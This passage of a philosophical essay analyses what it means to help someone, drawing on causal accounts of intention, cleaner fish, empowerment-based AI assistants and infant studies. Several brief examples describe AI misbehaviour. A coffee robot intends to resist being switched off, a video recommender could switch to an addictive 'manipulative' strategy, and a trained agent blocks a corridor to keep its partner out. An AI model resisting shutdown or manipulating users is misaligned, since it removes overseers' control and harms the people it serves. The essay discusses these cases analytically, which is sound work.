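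A different guarantee distinguishes the first two dealers. If a customer promises the tip whatever happens, the second dealer has no reason to move the token, so he was acting for the tip as well as the win. The promise makes no difference to the first dealer, who isn't interested in tips. The second dealer still intends the win, though only as a means. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, operate the espresso machine, and resist being switched off before it has finished. If the result of any of these steps were guaranteed without the robot acting, it could skip that step.

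The simple definition fails when someone has several reasons for an action. A dealer might value the win and the tidy table at 3 each, so that putting the token in the box is worth 5 to him after the effort. Leaving it is worth 3 if either the win or the tidying is guaranteed, which is less than 5, so by that definition he intends neither. Ward and colleagues correct this by letting us guarantee several outcomes at once. With both guaranteed, leaving the token is worth 6 and becomes the better choice. He intends both outcomes because guaranteeing only one would not be enough to make him leave it.

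On this account, the set of guaranteed outcomes must contain nothing unnecessary, so that side effects don't count as intended. For example, a woman gives to charity to help people, look good to her friends and reduce her taxes, and the charity also signs her up for its newsletter. She intends the three benefits but not the newsletter.

A person's intentions also depend on his beliefs. Ward and colleagues discuss a man called Louis who sets out to kill his uncle. On the way, he is so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him with the car. Someone can benefit another person in the same way. If a woman on her way to give her brother some money drops her purse, and he happens to find it, she has given him the money she meant to give him, but she did not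 intend to give it to him by dropping the purse.

An intention to help can also fail. A robotic surgeon may operate because the patient has a small chance of surviving with surgery and none without it. If the patient dies, the surgeon still intended to save him.

Ward and colleagues' last refinement limits an intention to circumstances where the action makes a difference. For example, a spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. If a signal doesn't arrive and a submarine sails into the minefield by chance, the spy didn't intentionally cause that, because it would have happened whatever he did.

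This helps explain a difference that Bottazzi and Troquard's logic left open, between a father who watches his son learning to use a spoon and a father who has fallen asleep. When the boy feeds himself successfully, watching makes no more difference than sleeping, so neither father intentionally causes that mouthful. But the watchful father stays awake to make sure the boy still gets his food when the spoon misses. He acts on that intention throughout the meal, even when the boy doesn't need help, whereas the sleeping father has no such intention.

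Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have a separate definition of intending to bring about a particular outcome, and Ward and colleagues find two faults in it. It allows an agent to intend an outcome that it can't influence, and to not intend the outcome that was its reason for acting. Both faults arise because the definition requires an intended outcome to be the best one possible. Suppose a dealer usually earns a tip of 3 when the player wins, but a drunk occasionally gives him 10 regardless of the result. By this definition, the dealer moves the token intending to bring about the tip of 10, and doesn't intend the 3 he was working for. By Ward and colleagues' definition, he intends the 3 and not the 10, which is more sensible.

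Their own example is a program that recommends videos and scores a point whenever the user watches. It can match the user's taste for comedy or drama, or show him something addictive. They call these strategies "helpful" and "manipulative", but both score equally well, so a program that follows the helpful one could switch without losing anything. Similarly, the tipped dealer would stop helping as soon as he could get his tip without a win. Intending someone's success as a means is enough for an intention to help, but the helpee can rely on it only while her success remains the best way to achieve the helper's own goal.

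The result of the test can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the causal diagram contains a path of arrows from the agent's choice through the outcome to the agent's utility. For Alba, the path runs from repairing the argument through the finished paper to her utility. If we treat the finished paper and the success of Simon's plan as the same outcome, she intends his success. If we draw Simon's satisfaction as a separate result of the paper, no arrow leads from it to her utility, so it is a side effect.

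The second diagram is better for deciding whether someone is helping, because it allows one outcome to occur without the other. If Simon lost interest in the paper but let Alba use his material, she might still repair the argument. The forecasting dealer likewise intends the token to match the player's choice, and whether she then gets what she wants does not affect its score. The test also strengthens the doubt about the bridge. Free materials would remove Alba's need to help, but an easier job for Simon would not, so she seems to be acting to get the materials.

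### Whatever the player wants

The first dealer in the table wants the player to win. This could mean that he likes to see her find tokens, or that he wants her to have whatever she wants, which at the moment is a token. The AI researcher Paul Christiano drew this distinction in 2018, when he defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. He meant this in the second sense, that the AI wants whatever its operator wants.

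The two kinds of dealer behave alike until the player bets on losing. Suppose both dealers hear about the bet and she is still about to open box 1. Putting the token in the box is still worth 2 to the dealer who likes to see her find tokens, and leaving it on the table is worth 0. To the dealer who wants her to have what she wants, leaving it on the table is now worth 3, because she gets her empty box and he saves the effort. Putting it in would be worth -1 to him, because it takes effort and doesn't get her what she wants.

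If the second dealer has not heard about the bet, he puts the token in the box and she loses her money. By Christiano's definition, he is still trying to do what she wants, although he does the opposite. The causal test gives the same result if we apply it to the situation as he understands it. He would have left the token alone if he had been sure she would get what she wanted anyway.

The second-order goal described by Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues has the same structure, as does the reward in an assistance game, since both change with the helpee's goal. But such an aim does not ensure that the helpee can get what she wants. The simpler block-building robot had one, yet it could leave a person with no way to get the squat shape.

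## Whether responsiveness without intention is enough

A Dealer C that looks up the player's wish in a table and a dealer who wants her to have whatever she wants may treat her identically for as long as she plays, though only the second intends her success. If that difference never affects her, we could drop the requirement of intention and say that anything goal-responsive helps her when it leaves her better off. But this proposal might count things as helping that don't help anyone, or exclude people who plainly do help.

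### A swindler, a market and a fish

The argument that responsiveness is not sufficient goes like this:

1. If responsiveness is sufficient, then whatever adjusts in a person's favour when her goal changes, and leaves her better off, is helping her.
2. Confidence tricksters, markets and some animals adjust in this way and leave others better off.
3. They are not helping.
4. Responsiveness is therefore not sufficient.

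Suppose a trickster learns that a widow wants to live off her savings. For a year he pays her a generous monthly "return", hoping she will come to trust him with everything she has. If she had wanted a house by the sea, he would have found her a bargain, so he seems responsive to her goals. A defender of responsiveness can object that her goal is a secure old age and the scheme as a whole works against it. But suppose the trickster dies at the end of the year, before he has taken anything. She keeps the money, and he only ever gave her what she wanted. It still seems wrong to say that he was helping her with her retirement.

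The trickster also has an intention, which is a problem for the other side. He made the payments to please her because her satisfaction was his way of getting at the rest, much as a dealer on commission intends the player to win. Anyone who thinks it is enough to intend her success as a means must either accept that the payments were help or add a condition about his motive or plans.

Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) describes, in its "invisible hand" passage, a merchant who invests at home for his own security and so raises the income of the whole country without trying to. Prices work in a similar way. When a town's buyers want umbrellas instead of sunhats, the price of umbrellas rises and traders bring more of them, without any trader trying to keep the town dry. Smith's butcher, who sells us our dinner out of self-interest, is a different case. He intends us to have the meat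 we ask for, because that is what we pay him for, and Smith's remark concerns only his motive.

One objection is that a market responds to purchases, not goals. A man who wants to quit smoking but keeps buying cigarettes will still find them in the shops, and a woman with no money has no effect on the price of bread, however much she wants it. By the goal-swap test, a market therefore resembles Dealer B. The reply is that every helper needs some way to find out what people want, and traders do it through purchases. This reply works only for buyers who want what they buy and can afford what they want.

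The cleaner fish *Labroides dimidiatus* eats parasites off other reef fish, called its clients. Triki, Li Richter and colleagues (2025) write in *The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging* that cleaners would rather eat the mucus that protects a client's skin, and that a client often jolts when bitten. A client that can visit other cleaners may then swim away, while one that depends on the local cleaner may chase it. Cleaners become more cooperative in later encounters, and clients are better off overall. But the cleaner, like the market, is adjusting to what clients do.

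### When gain and success come apart

In all three cases, the supposed helper benefits from serving the helpee. A defender of responsiveness could therefore propose a stricter test, in which the helper's gain and the helpee's success require different actions, to see which one the helper pursues. The trickster fails this test because he will take the savings as soon as he safely can.

Cleaner fish also fail this test. Triki and colleagues report that when an experimenter anaesthetises a client fish, so that it can neither leave nor give chase, cleaners scrape at it indiscriminately. In four experiments without clients, the researchers offered cleaners fish flakes and prawn on Plexiglas plates. The flakes stood for parasites and the prawn, which cleaners prefer, stood for mucus. When a cleaner ate prawn, the experimenter pulled the plate away. Cleaners learned to eat against their preference,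 even though a plate cannot benefit from their restraint.

Cleaners that had just eaten gave real clients fewer jolts than hungry cleaners did, even though they needed the clients less. Triki and colleagues explain that a bite of mucus is worth less to a full cleaner, while the risk of losing the client stays the same. In the plate experiments, eating first made cleaners more restrained only when the temptation was low.

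Some cleaners even do something like the trickster's routine. They stroke a small client with their fins, which attracts larger fish that have been watching, and then bite the larger fish. In *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse*, Binning, Rey and colleagues (2017) injected cleaners with the stress hormone cortisol, which raises their need for energy. Cleaners from a reef crowded with clients then stroked small clients more often and bit large clients more than small ones. Cleaners from a quieter reef bit more, especially small clients. The researchers caution that they compared only two sites, and that the difference at the crowded reef came mostly from fewer bites to small clients. They could not check whether a bite to a large client directly followed the stroking, so the evidence for a deceptive strategy is suggestive at best.

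Markets fail the test whenever buyers can't tell what they are getting. If watered milk looks and tastes like whole milk, a dairy that adds water can undercut its rivals.

But a paid assistant may also fail the test, as the dealer would if someone guaranteed his commission. Clavien and Chapuisat (2012) give a sharper example in *Altruism – A Philosophical Analysis*, where they imagine discovering that Mother Teresa served the poor of Calcutta only because she feared going to Hell. They say we would hardly call her an altruist. She would also fail the test, since a guarantee of Heaven would have ended her work. Yet it would be absurd to conclude that she had not helped the people she fed and nursed.

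Some paid assistants pass the test. A nurse on a fixed salary earns the same whether or not she fetches a patient another blanket, and she faces many such choices a day. If she fetches the blanket, she passes. The test therefore identifies people who would help without a reward. It is useful for choosing whom to rely on, but too strict as a definition of helping.

So failing the test can't be what stops a market from helping, because the dealer on commission fails it too and still helps. Unlike the market, he has an aim, since he is trying to get the player to win. This is a good but inconclusive reason to require an intention. Someone can reply that markets do help people, in the sense in which rain helps crops. And of the three cases, only the trickster is clearly goal-responsive, and he has the intention. The real test case is Dealer C with the fixed table, which is goal-responsive and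 intends nothing. Whether Dealer C helps the player is the point in dispute, so the third premise can't assume that it does not.

### Elephants and beetles

Biologists can define helping without requiring an intention or a response to the recipient's goal. In *Social semantics* (2007), West, Griffin and Gardner note that other biologists use both "cooperation" and "helping" for behaviour that benefits a recipient, whether or not it leaves the actor worse off. West and colleagues think that defining cooperation by benefit alone is too broad, because it would include an elephant dropping dung that a dung beetle can use. They count a behaviour as cooperation only if natural selection favours it at least partly because of its benefit to the recipient.

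Two species of bacteria that feed on each other's waste illustrate the difference between benefiting another organism and cooperating with it. Both species benefit, but neither is cooperating, because each would produce its waste anyway. But species A might evolve to produce more waste because this feeds species B, which then produces more of the waste that A eats. A's extra waste would count as cooperation, although no bacterium intends anything. A trait is cooperative if selection maintains it because it benefits another organism, even if it first evolved for another reason.

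This criterion sensibly separates two of the cleaner fish's behaviours. Eating parasites feeds the cleaner, so the client's relief could be a by-product, like the beetle's meal. But refraining from eating mucus benefits the cleaner only by keeping clients from leaving or attacking. Selection presumably favours this restraint partly because it benefits clients, so it can count as cooperation even though it disappears when the client is unconscious.

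A similar criterion could apply to machines. If the casino keeps Dealer C's table because it gives players what they ask for, the benefit to players explains why the table is there, but it does not explain Dealer A's habit.

An obvious objection to the selection criterion is that it can classify identical acts differently. The first bacterium to produce extra waste feeds its neighbours just as its descendants will, but it doesn't count as cooperating, as they do, because selection has not yet favoured the trait. This hardly matters to West and colleagues, who want to explain how such traits persist. Clavien and Chapuisat separate that question from what drives an individual. Worker ants are altruists in the biologists' sense because they raise the queen's offspring at the expense of their own reproduction, though they lack the mental capacity to think about anyone's welfare. A human mother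 may care deeply about her children's welfare, but she is not an altruist in that sense, because raising them adds to her own reproductive success. The selection criterion is useful for classifying traits and designs, but we can't use it to decide whether a stranger who stops to change a tyre is helping, because his action need not have a history of selection.

### Helpers who would not have responded

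The opposite argument is that someone can help without being goal-responsive:

1. If responsiveness is necessary, nobody helps a person unless he would have acted differently, in her favour, had her goal been different.
2. Some people would not have.
3. They help all the same.
4. Responsiveness is therefore not necessary.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student of literature who wants James Joyce's *Ulysses* to have readers who love and understand it, but who doesn't care whether those readers are better off. If his neighbour wanted to get through the novel and he spent a month of evenings explaining it to her, he would surely have helped her read it, even if he wouldn't have spent five minutes teaching her chess had she wanted to learn that instead.

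A defender can answer by proposing a weaker condition. Perhaps a helper need not be ready to serve other goals, as long as he would stop if the helpee no longer had this one. The student meets this condition if he would leave his neighbour alone once she lost interest. Dealer B still fails it, because it goes on supplying tokens after the player has bet on losing.

Another of Clavien and Chapuisat's examples, slightly altered, causes more trouble. In their version, a father ruins himself to put his son through law school, unaware that the son dreams of being a ballet dancer. He means well but does nothing for his son's ambition. If the son instead wants to be a lawyer, and qualifies because his father paid, then the father has clearly helped. But he would have paid for law school even if the son had dreamed of ballet, so he fails the weaker condition as well. The father was lucky, as a defender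 might say, that his plan suited his son, but it was no accident that his son became a lawyer. If we count him as a helper, as I think most people would, we do so because of his intention and not because he was responsive to his son's goal.

Counterfactuals can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the helper. Suppose a nurse who would gladly fetch whatever a patient wants brings him the water he asks for. Unknown to her, a supervisor would have locked the supply room if the patient had asked for anything else. She would not have met any other request, but the lock doesn't make her less of a helper. Now suppose instead that the nurse is so anxious that an unexpected request would make her panic and lose all wish to help. Philosophers call this kind of disposition "finkish". C. B. Martin introduced the idea in 1994 with the example of a device that cuts the current in a live wire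 whenever something touches it. The wire is live until it is touched, even though touching it would never produce a shock.

The usual repair, which David Lewis proposed in 1997, is to ask what would happen if whatever underlies the disposition stayed in place. The nurse passes this test because she would then help with other requests. Someone who thinks helping requires an intention will point out that, in her case, her willingness is what stays in place. But for a lookup table it would be the table's contents, so the repair does not by itself make intention a requirement.

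### Help for someone whose goal is unknown

AI researchers have built assistants that don't try to work out what a person wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed in *AvE* that an assistant can instead increase the person's empowerment, the technical term for her ability to affect her surroundings.

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained an "altruistic" agent to keep as many options as possible open for another agent, the leader. In the simplest version, the altruistic agent's reward depended on how many different states the leader could reach within a set number of steps. In one grid world, the leader wanted an apple behind a door that stayed open only while the altruistic agent stood on a switch. When trained to look far enough ahead, the altruistic agent went to the switch and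 stayed there. It could observe whether the apple was still there, but its reward depended only on how many options the leader had. It would presumably have done the same if the leader had wanted something else behind the door, or nothing there at all.

In another grid world, the door is always open and the apple lies at the end of a narrow corridor, where the leader can get it alone. But the corridor offers few places to go, and under some settings in which the altruistic agent was trained to look only a short way ahead, it blocked the entrance to keep the leader out. When trained to look further ahead, it moved aside. A defender of responsiveness can fairly say that this agent is helpful only when the leader's goal lies where there are many options.

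Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, give a reason to expect such agreement on average. They measure how much a person's current action tells an observer about the states she will later reach, and add this up over time to get her "effective empowerment", E. They prove that

√E ≤ (β/e) J

where J is the reward she can expect, averaged over all the goals she might have, β measures how reliably she chooses better actions, and e is about 2.718. Raising E therefore raises the minimum value of J. The proof assumes that her possible goals are spread evenly over every state, that every state is reachable, and that the assistant looks far enough ahead. It says nothing about any particular goal. Myers and colleagues themselves point out that having a child leaves a couple with fewer holiday destinations, and that nobody wants an assistant to obstruct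 them for that reason.

Their assistant did well in a cooking game with a simulated human partner. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 39 when it tried to infer the partner's reward. Evidently, an assistant can do worse by guessing a goal badly than by not guessing at all.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to an assistant that suggests code. They used a language model to estimate how predictable each next stretch of code was in programs that people had written, then trained the assistant to write the longest continuation that stayed above a threshold of predictability. The assistant fills in routine code and stops where the programmer has a decision to make. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a comparison assistant 78% of the time and deleted 26% fewer of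 the characters they had accepted.

Ellis and colleagues say that the assistant need not know the programmer's intention. That is true of its training, but its suggestions depend on the code so far, and a programmer who wanted a different program would usually have written different code. The assistant is therefore at least indirectly responsive to the programmer's goal, which makes it a weaker counterexample than the agent on the switch.

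A person can also have influence that doesn't help her reach her goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that can set up a person's surroundings in one of two ways. She has one of four possible goals, and she gets three moves. In the first arrangement, she can reach any of the goals. In the second, she can't reach any of them, but she has a board of seven switches and can flip one on each move or leave them alone. The board allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different histories, or 9 bits of influence. The first arrangement allows only 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits, because she can either reach one of the four goals on one of the three moves or reach none. A robot that maximises her influence would therefore give her the board, even though it leaves all her possible goals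 out of reach.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues contrast this with a measure from Heitzig and Potham, which asks, for each goal she might have, how likely she would be to attain it if she pursued it. If C(g) is that probability for goal g, her power is

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where ζ is a number above 1 that gives extra weight to reliable success. The helper in this framework doesn't know her goal, but we can calculate the same sum for one that does. With ζ = 2, the dealers come out as follows.

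| Dealer | Chance of a token if she wants one | Chance of an empty box if she wants one | Her power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Always matches the box she opens | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always uses box 2, and she knows it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives her what she wants | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who has learned a dealer's rigid habit is as powerful as she would be with a dealer devoted to her wishes. The measure is a good guide to what she can achieve, but it doesn't show why she can achieve it.

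Giving one person more options can leave someone else with fewer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses grid worlds in which an assistant learns to help a user while a bystander moves around the same space. The researchers designed these worlds to measure what the bystander loses, both when the assistant maximises the user's empowerment and when it infers the user's goals.

The agent on the switch is a problem for both sides of the main dispute because it isn't goal-responsive and doesn't intend the leader to get the apple. If someone guaranteed the leader the apple, the agent would still stay on the switch to keep other options open. Yet the leader gets the apple because the agent acted to give it more choice. This seems to me to be help with being free to act rather than with getting the apple, as when someone lends a friend a car without asking where she is going. If so,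 neither condition covers every kind of help.

### Two kinds of counterfactual

Responsiveness sounds like a pattern of conduct and intention like a state of mind, but under the causal definition of intention, both depend on what would be true in other circumstances. Whether an agent intends an outcome depends on what would be best for the agent if that outcome were guaranteed anyway. One might therefore suspect that the dispute is empty. Anyone who knew what a dealer would do under every possible change to the player's goal, and under every possible guarantee, would know whether he was goal-responsive and whether he intended her to win, and would have nothing left to find out.

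Even so, a dealer can have either property without the other, because one concerns changes to her goal and the other concerns changes to whether her success needs the dealer's action. The dealer with the fixed table is goal-responsive but would keep consulting it if her success were certain. The dealer who simply likes to see her find tokens intends her to win, but he would carry on after she had bet on losing.

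The causal definition also requires more than a list of what the dealer would do. It uses his beliefs and preferences to work out which action would be best by them. The nurse with the locked supply room still counts as intending to help, because the lock limits what she can do without changing what she prefers. A table has no preferences to start from. We could pretend that it has some, in the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance, but this would fail once someone crossed the chutes and the table kept sending tokens to the wrong box. So the choice between responsiveness and intention is a real one, but intentions aren't wholly hidden, because they affect conduct too.

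### Debts to rivers

The question matters partly because it affects when we owe gratitude. In *On Benefits*, written in the first century, the Roman philosopher Seneca says that a benefit lies in the giver's state of mind and not in the thing given. He argues that we owe nothing to rivers, even if they carry our ships and water our fields. He also gives the example of a tyrant who had no reason to thank the man who came to kill him but instead cut open his tumour and cured him.

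Seneca is nearly as strict about people who serve us purely for their own benefit. He compares them to a farmer who feeds his cattle well, and he would presumably say the same of the dealer on commission. But he doesn't object to benefactors gaining from their help, as long as they had us in mind too. Once a doctor has made his rounds and collected his fee, we owe him nothing more, unless he worried about us more than his job required. In that case, we owe him something as a friend.

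Seneca's view can't settle whether helping requires an intention, because gratitude requires more than an intention. The widow's trickster intended to please her, but she owes him nothing. At most, the river example shows that an unintended benefit creates no debt, and someone can accept that while still saying that the river helped the merchants.

Modern philosophers disagree about whether gratitude requires goodwill. Patrick Fitzgerald argued in 1998 that people can be properly grateful even to those who harm them, and discussed the Dalai Lama's gratitude towards the Chinese for the chance to practise patience. Tony Manela separates being grateful *to* someone from being glad *that* something happened, which he thinks is better called appreciation. On his view, the attacker can appreciate the defender's own goal but has nobody to thank for it. Fitzgerald's cases are harder to redescribe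 as appreciation because the gratitude is directed at particular people, but they don't show that those people were helping.

Philip Pettit's *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015) argues that some goods, including friendship and respect, require people to provide benefits across a range of possible circumstances, not just the actual ones. If you do me favours but would stop as soon as they became slightly inconvenient, you are not my friend. The range has limits, since a friend need not stand by me if I commit murder.

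The test that separates success from gain was too strict for helping, but it is about right here. The dealer on commission helps the player but is not her friend, because he would stop supporting her if the commission ended. The father who would have paid only for law school did help his son, but the son may reasonably feel that something was missing when he learns that his father would not have paid for ballet.

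Dependability alone isn't enough for friendship either. A trust fund that pays the player's rent in good years and bad may be more reliable than anyone she knows. But Pettit thinks the guarantee comes from the friend's disposition towards her, and a fund has no attitude towards her.

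## How people judge who has helped

An example like Seneca's river persuades only readers who share his reaction to it. Psychologists and economists have collected such reactions from many people, but they have rarely asked directly whether someone helped. More often they have asked who was responsible for a result, who acted intentionally, or what offer a person would accept.

### Moving boxes for someone else

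Wu and colleagues tested whether people consider both what a helper intended and what difference the helper made. In their game, an agent called red tries to reach a star on a small grid before time runs out. Boxes that red can't move may block its way. A second agent, blue, takes turns with red and can push or pull a box. Blue gains nothing from the star itself. Its utility follows the earlier formula for a helper, with a weight w of 1 on red's reward when it wants to help and −1 when it wants to hinder.

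The model of an observer has two parts. One part infers blue's intention by inverse planning, or reasoning backwards from actions to the goal that would explain them. It starts with help and hindrance equally likely. Suppose a helper would pull a certain box aside with probability 0.6 and a hinderer with probability 0.1. If blue pulls the box aside, the probability that it is helping rises from 0.5 to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 0.86. The model updates this probability again after every move.

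The other part removes blue from the game and lets red play again 1,000 times, with some randomness in its moves. If red reached the star with blue present but reaches it in only 200 of the runs without blue, the probability that blue made the difference is 80%. This is the comparative idea of benefit, turned into a theory of what people imagine when they judge. The model then adds the two parts together:

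Responsibility = α + β₁ × Intention + β₂ × Counterfactual

"Intention" is how confident the observer is that blue wanted the result that occurred, and "Counterfactual" is how likely it is that the result would have been different without blue. The numbers α, β₁ and β₂ come from fitting the formula to people's ratings.

In the first experiment, 200 people watched 30 short animations online. One group of 50 rated whether blue intended to help or hinder, and another rated whether red would have succeeded without blue. A third rated blue's effort, and the last rated how responsible blue was for red's success or failure. The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.93 for intention and 0.97 for whether red would have succeeded without blue, where 1 is a perfect match.

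Participants' judgments of the animations show why both parts matter. In two animations, they rated blue's intention and effort similarly, and red reached the star. But red could have reached it without blue in only one of them, and participants held blue less responsible for that success. In a third animation, red succeeded although blue was trying to stop it, and participants assigned blue little responsibility.

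### A hinderer that wants to look helpful

In the second experiment, each agent reasons about the other. Red tries to guess blue's goal, and may wait for blue to clear a path. Blue can exploit this because the researchers also gave it the goal of appearing helpful or unhelpful, regardless of its real aim. In one animation, blue picks up a box as if to move it out of the way, then leaves it where it was. Red has to turn back and runs out of time.

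This time 150 people, again in groups of 50, judged 24 animations. They generally recognised what blue really wanted, and one remarked on "how crafty Blue would lure Red". The model's predictions correlated with their ratings at 0.94 for intention and 0.88 for the counterfactual question.

Wu and colleagues predicted responsibility in both experiments from the other groups' average ratings of intention and difference-making. They compared several prediction methods, including one that replaced these ratings with visible features such as the result and the number of steps each agent took.

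| What the prediction uses | Correlation with responsibility, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Intention and counterfactual | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Intention only | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual only | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Effort and counterfactual | 0.74 | – |
| Visible features only | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Effort is a poor substitute for intention because blue can work just as hard to block red as to help it. The combined formula did best in both experiments, but in the first it was only slightly better than intention alone.

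The weights also changed between the experiments. β₁ fell from 0.69 in the first to 0.38 in the second, while β₂ rose from 0.25 to 0.55. Suppose red succeeds and observers rate blue's wish for that success at 90 out of 100. If they also rate the chance that red would have failed without blue at 90, the fitted formulas give blue a responsibility rating of 87 in the first experiment and 89 in the second. If they rate that chance at 10, the responsibility ratings are 67 and 45.

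Individuals also differed from the average. The combined formula best described 30 of the 50 people who rated responsibility in the first experiment, but only 14 in the second. For the others in the second experiment, intention alone or the counterfactual alone was a better fit. Wu and colleagues suggest that the more complicated scenes made people less certain, so they relied on different things. Some people may also care more about intentions than others do.

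A third experiment examined the helpee's contribution to the outcome. The same red and blue agents met twice, and red always failed in the second round. In six of the 12 scenarios, blue cleared a path both times, but red ignored it the second time and took another route. In the other six, blue blocked red the same way both times. Of the 100 participants, half saw both rounds and half saw only the second.

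People who had seen both rounds held red more responsible for its failure (72.7 out of 100, against 44.0) and blue less (49.9 against 59.5). The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the ratings of blue. For red, the researchers instead simulated what would have happened if red had learned the right lesson from the first round, and the correlation was 0.79.

### Responsibility without help

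These participants rated responsibility, not whether blue had helped. Someone can be responsible for an outcome without helping, as when a hinderer is fully responsible for a failure. A bully may be partly responsible for his victim becoming a champion boxer, but few people would say that he helped. Someone can also help without being very responsible for the outcome. If a hundred volunteers search for a lost child, each of them helps with the search, although most are only slightly responsible for her being found.

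The first two experiments also omitted the cases that would distinguish between the definitions of help. They were designed so that whenever blue's presence clearly changed the result, blue had wanted that change. Blue never got red to the star by accident, like the defender who deflects the ball into his own net. A well-meaning blue also never ruined an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded, like the child who slows down the shopping.

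The formula still produces a number for an accidental helper. If observers rate blue's wish for the success at 10 and the chance that blue made the difference at 90, the formula gives a responsibility of 32 with the first experiment's weights and 59 with the second's. Both numbers are extrapolations, and they differ so much that they offer little guidance about how people would judge such a helper.

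### What the chairman's critics were denying

In a story by Knobe, a chairman approves a programme that will help the environment, but he does not care about that effect. Most people denied that he had helped the environment intentionally. When the programme instead harmed the environment and he cared just as little, 82% of participants said he had harmed it intentionally.

Knobe found the same pattern with a lieutenant who sends soldiers to the top of a hill, knowing that this will move them into or out of the enemy's line of fire. He also asked participants to rate, from 0 to 6, how much blame or praise each man deserved. Blame averaged 4.8 in the harmful versions, and praise averaged 1.4 in the helpful ones. In the *Many Labs 2* project, published in 2018, laboratories in many countries repeated the chairman experiment with several thousand people and found a large difference in the same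 direction, which makes the effect one of the better established results in this field.

Knobe's data don't show whether people think helping requires an intention. The question was whether the chairman *intentionally* helped, and participants had already read that the environment "was helped". Someone who answered no could have meant that he helped without intending to, or that he didn't help at all and the programme did.

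People judge the two stories differently, which is a further reason for caution. The chairman has the same attitude to the side effect in both, so people can't be using "intentionally" only to describe what he was aiming at. They may be using it partly to express blame. If so, their reluctance to say that he intentionally helped may reflect how much credit they think he deserves more than what he did.

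### Puppets that push others up a hill

Infants can't answer questions about helping, so researchers show them puppets and observe which ones they prefer. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a character that tried and failed to climb a hill. A second character then pushed it up, and a third pushed it down. When an experimenter offered the infants these last two, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

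Later experiments seemed to show that infants also consider what a helper knows. In a 2013 study by Hamlin and others, a puppet repeatedly chose one of two toys before barriers blocked both. A second puppet then gave it access to its favourite, and a third gave it access to the other toy. Infants preferred the second puppet, but only if that puppet had seen the earlier choices. In 2017, Brandon Woo and others reported that ten-month-olds preferred a deliberate helper to an accidental one. According to the review by Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues, infants show no preference for accidental helpers, but they do reach for a helper that tries and fails.

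These findings seem to support an intention requirement, because the ignorant and accidental helpers did as much good as the others. But Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues point out that an infant's reach reflects both understanding and preference. An infant who doesn't reach for an ignorant helper may not regard what the helper did as helping, or may regard it as helping and still not want to play with that helper. An adult can likewise agree that the defender helped the attacker to score without wanting him on their team.

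Reaching also makes sense as a measure only if infants expect a puppet that helped someone else to be nice to them too. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* raises the possibility that infants instead take help as a sign that the helper cares about the particular individual it helped. An infant who thought this would have less reason to reach for the helper.

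### Doubts about the preference itself

In the original hill show, the climber bounced when it reached the top. Critics found that infants were drawn to whichever character they had seen with the bouncing climber, whether or not that character had helped. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, compared this explanation with a social one. She argued that infants' preferences depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal, because its gaze let them tell what it was trying to do.

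Other laboratories had trouble finding the preference at all. In *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (2015), Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues twice failed to reproduce an experiment in which 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen a puppet that helped another open a box. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone repeated the hill experiment with animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin. Sixteen of the 32 infants reached for the helper.

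The largest test came from ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiments together. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports its attempt to replicate the hill experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents. The researchers tested 1,018 infants and analyzed results from 567, who were between five and a half and ten and a half months old. The helper was preferred by 49.34%. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.85% preferred the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other. The researchers conclude that the preference in this experiment is weaker than earlier estimates, absent, or later to develop.

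Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, report a more encouraging result with a different scene, in which a bear drops its ball and one rabbit returns it while another runs away with it. The researchers showed this scene to 24 infants over video calls and then measured how long each infant looked at each rabbit. Twenty-two looked longer at the helper, and the average looking times were 10.06 seconds for the helper and 6.58 seconds for the hinderer. An earlier meta-analysis had suggested that infants' preference for helpers was stronger in the ball scene than in the box scene.

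But the preference was less reliable when one rabbit acted out of character on one of its five turns. When this happened on the last turn, 27 of 48 infants looked longer at the more helpful rabbit. One of the planned analyses found a preference, but others did not. When it happened on the first turn, Woo and colleagues found no sign of a preference.

The ManyBabies result makes the experiments on ignorant and accidental helpers harder to interpret, though it doesn't directly contradict them, since they used different scenes. If infants don't reliably prefer deliberate helpers, their lack of preference for accidental ones is weak evidence that they care about intentions. Infants who do choose a helper over a hinderer might only be avoiding the hinderer.

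### Which one helped?

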